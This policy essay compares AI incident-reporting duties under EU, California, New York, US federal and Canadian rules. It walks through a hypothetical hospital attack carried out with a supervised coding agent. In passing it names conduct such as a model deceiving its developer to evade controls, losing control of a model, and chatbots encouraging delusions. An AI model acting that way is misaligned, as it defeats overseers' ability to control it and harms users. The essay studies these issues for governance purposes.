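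Two guides to AI security incidents deal mainly with attacks on AI systems, such as hijacked agents, and offer much less help when a customer uses a working model to attack somebody else. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published one in January 2025, a playbook on how companies can voluntarily share information about these incidents. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published the other later that year, a framework for responding to them.

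The person on duty and a named deputy should also have the authority to suspend a single account or key without calling a meeting. NIST expects an organisation's leaders to decide on drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service, which is reasonable for withdrawing a whole model. But if suspending an account needs four approvals, and each takes six hours to get at the weekend, the provider has used up 24 hours, the shortest deadline in the American laws. A rehearsal held at the weekend would expose this delay.

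Investigators should save the relevant conversations on the first day. They should also write down when the company learned each fact, because the legal deadlines start then.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework summarises the company's written plan for responding to incidents. Reports of possible incidents can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether a report qualifies as an incident and how severe it is, and response teams then establish its cause, scope and impact. Afterwards, OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". This is weaker than NIST's advice, and providers should require a review after any case involving serious harm.

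The framework also leaves reporting until the end, using information from the investigation and repair. That order won't always work, because some reporting deadlines expire during the investigation. The framework names the OpenAI companies responsible for complying with American and European rules, but it doesn't identify who can suspend a customer at night.

OpenAI's November account of how it manages frontier risk includes a section on incident response and disclosure. Employees can flag safety incidents for possible publication, EconoTimes reported, and disagreements go to the company's Safety Advisory Group. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on September 16 along with six misalignment reports, sets out more detailed disclosure rules. Those rules cover models that behave in unexpected or concerning ways, and do not clearly cover a model that helps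 a criminal as instructed.

### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

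An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days for these models, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough. The company must then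 send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution, and keep its records for at least five years.

Signing the code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines. A company that hasn't signed must still obey Article 55. From August 2, 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

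### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will follow on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The changes brought the act closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum for each later violation fell from $30 million to $3 million.

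Both laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They put extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which the text published by the New York State Senate defines as one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
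- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which then causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The second item is the most relevant to user misuse, and it is narrowly defined. A catastrophic risk means that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". California's definitions are nearly the same.

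An incident counts as a critical safety incident only if it has caused actual harm or the model itself has deceived its developer. If a provider closes an account halfway through a user's attempt to make a biological weapon, and nobody has been hurt, the misuse alone is not a reportable critical safety incident.

The two states differ most in their reporting deadlines. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe one has. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, that urgent report goes to the police or another suitable authority. The developer must still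 file the 72-hour report, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The public will learn little from individual reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that people can't get them through public-records requests in California, and that the versions shared with legislators may leave out what companies call trade secrets. New York also exempts such reports from its public-records law. California's emergency office will publish a yearly summary from 2027, and New York's new office will do the same from 2028.

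A New York report must include the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. It need not include when the misuse began or how the company found it, so even a complete set of reports might reveal nothing about how long detection takes.

New York can also fine large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law has a similar weakness, because the state holds companies to their commitments but has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement then depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

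### Washington and the White House Accord

The Trump administration would prefer a single national standard, and in an executive order of December 11, 2025, it told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In October 2026, OpenAI was still calling for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which suggests that companies did not yet have a single national rule to follow.

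New York's office can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent and developers send New York copies of their reports. California's emergency office may also accept a federal standard, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that companies should have: internal controls, a team that checks whether these controls and the company's detection systems work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological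 and chemical risks during deployment as well as training, so they would probably catch some misuse by users.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Mascellino's account mentions no duty to report incidents to the government. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

It also came without dates, which the companies added in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire them by December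 and learn nothing about its monitoring for another year.

### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

When a user misuses a model, European and American incident rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Canadians have mainly been debating whether a provider should have to warn the police beforehand. As of May 27, 2026, three months after the shooting, Giansante found no clear legal framework requiring AI companies to give such warnings.

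In February, Canada's AI minister and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations and decide whether to tell the police. That would take some of the decision away from OpenAI. It would also show private conversations to more people, and it could work only if the experts were available as quickly as OpenAI's own reviewers.

The chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and Prince George wanted governments to stop children under 16 from using AI tools. Giansante objects that this would leave companies free to decide what to do about dangerous users of any age. The age limit would not have applied to the attacker, who was 18 at the time of the shooting.

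| Rule | Who is covered | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the fixed deadlines apply to the Code's signatories | Death or other serious harm, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
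| California SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | A critical safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
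| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Nothing | Boards receive reports from the internal teams and auditors | None for incidents |
| Canada, as of May 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | None |

### A death at a hospital

Suppose that at 10 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027, a hospital in Lyon tells a large American provider that somebody has broken into the hospital's network and locked its laboratory computers. A patient died on Sunday after doctors waited hours for blood results. The attacker left files that point to one of the provider's accounts. The logs show a user directing a coding agent through the break-in over three days, reading its results and telling it what to try next. The provider meets the revenue and computing thresholds in both American laws, and it has signed the European Code and the White House Accord.

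On Monday, the provider suspends the account, saves the conversations and tells the hospital which other systems the attacker reached. It must also decide whether to refer the case to the police. None of the incident-reporting rules settles these questions, although these are the decisions that could still prevent harm.

The 24-hour deadline in California and New York would expire on Tuesday morning. The hospital's location doesn't exempt the case from New York's law, which depends on where the model is developed, deployed or operating. But the deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and this attack isn't one. Nobody accessed the model's weights, since using a model through an account doesn't count as access to them. The agent followed its user's instructions, so the provider didn't lose control of it, and it didn't deceive the provider. The only remaining ground is catastrophic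 risk, which requires far more than one death. Even with enough deaths, the attack wouldn't qualify, because the user closely supervised the agent.

By Wednesday, a signatory of the European Code must report any serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This deadline probably doesn't apply if the hospital can restore its laboratory from backups, but the provider should report if the attacker destroyed those too.

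New York's 72-hour deadline passes on Thursday morning, and the developer again has nothing to report. By then, investigators may be less sure how closely the user supervised the agent. They may find that the user typed one sentence before going to bed and let the agent do the rest. That might satisfy the condition about human oversight, but the harm would still be too small to require a report.

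The first report that the provider clearly ought to make is due on Saturday, January 16, five days after it learned of its model's role in a serious cybersecurity breach. The provider could cover the death in the same report, although the Code gives it until Thursday, January 21 to report that. The Act covers incidents as well as malfunctions and includes indirect harm, so the company's lawyers would have a weak argument if they objected that the model worked as designed and that the crime was the user's. A reasonable suspicion is enough under the Code, so the duty to report the death doesn't depend on doctors establishing whether the delay killed the patient, though the lawyers might want to wait for that.

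California's 15-day period ends on Tuesday, January 26, and the provider has nothing to file there either. If the case is still open, the provider's next update in Europe is due by February 13, four weeks after the first report. Under the accord, the provider should already have an auditor, who could investigate why three days of hacking went unnoticed, but the minimum standards for the provider's controls are not due until January 31.

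Whether the provider must report the incident depends heavily on where the patient was. If the hospital were in Buffalo, the provider could argue that the European duty doesn't cover harm outside the EU. It might then not have to report the incident to anyone, even though the patient died in a state with its own AI incident law. The hospital would still have duties under health and data-protection law.

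The American definitions would cover the case only if the attack hit several hospitals and killed or seriously injured at least 51 people, or did more than $1 billion in damage. Even then, the provider would have to show how the agent worked. It would have to report the attack if the criminal left the agent unsupervised, but apparently not if the criminal approved every step, even if the same people were hurt.

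### Why most bans go unreported

Real cases fall outside the American definitions just as easily. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, who got tactical advice from ChatGPT according to Mother Jones, killed eight people and hurt about 25 others. SB 53 was already in force, but the attack fell outside its definition because there were fewer than 51 casualties, none of the listed weapons were involved, and a person carried it out. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, but no deaths or damage on the scale the laws require have been publicly reported. European rules would probably cover some of its break-ins as serious cybersecurity breaches.

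A typical ban is much further from any of these thresholds. Phishing emails, resold accounts and fake political posts may do real damage, but a provider can seldom connect that damage to a death, a major breach or the other harms on the European list. Nearly all of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would therefore have required no incident report under any of these rules. American providers do, however, have a separate duty to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC.

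### Should providers have to report more?

New York's law contains a good argument for a wider reporting duty. The state legislature found that prompt reporting allows the government to monitor whether advanced capabilities "may pose a threat to the public". A regulator that receives reports only of catastrophes will get very few warnings before the first one. If it also received reports of the hospital case and similar cases at other companies, it could notice that the same group had moved between providers, which no single provider can see in its own logs.

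Current laws also don't make clear what a report achieves. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's threshold is high and that the consequences of reporting are unclear. Dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 14 companies calling for incident reporting modelled on cybersecurity, with timely disclosure to users, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags ‘High’ Cyber Risk as State AGs Warn Industry*. Their main concern was chatbots that encourage delusions, so the letter only indirectly supports reporting users' crimes.

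Opponents of a reporting duty are right that its broadest version would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. If Anthropic had reported every ban in the first half of 2026, regulators would have received about 63,000 reports a day from one company. Spending ten minutes on each would have required more than 1,300 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Most reports would have concerned spam, resale or accounts in unsupported countries, and many would have disclosed private conversations to the government for no good reason.

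Vague duties encourage over-reporting even at lower volumes. Hochul complained that New York's original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. A company that can be fined for failing to report, but not for reporting too much, will report anything doubtful, especially if it has only 72 hours to decide.

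But a wider duty could cover only some bans. Anthropic's study of malicious cyber activity included 832 banned accounts over a year, or 16 a week. A regulator that spent four hours on each would need fewer than two full-time staff. Only 54 of those users, about one a week, had Claude help them move through a victim's network. Anthropic left out accounts with too little detail, and other companies would add their own cases, but the total would still be manageable. New York could recover the cost, because its act makes large developers pay the new office's expenses.

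A more serious problem is that a provider can report only what it notices. The American deadlines start at discovery or reasonable belief, so a company that barely monitors its users would file few reports and look safer than one that investigates thoroughly. A wider reporting duty would make this worse unless the law also required a minimum level of monitoring and let someone test whether companies meet it, for example with planted accounts. The accord's auditors could run those tests, but only if the companies gave them access and published the results.

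The most useful change would be to require a report whenever a provider reasonably believes that its model contributed to a death, a serious injury or a break-in at an essential service, whether or not a person supervised the model. For everything else, regulators could ask for quarterly totals, broken down by type of misuse and detection method. New York may be able to do some of this without a new law, since Wiley notes that the state's office can consider additional reporting requirements. But the office can't change the definition of a critical safety incident, so including the hospital case would take another amendment.
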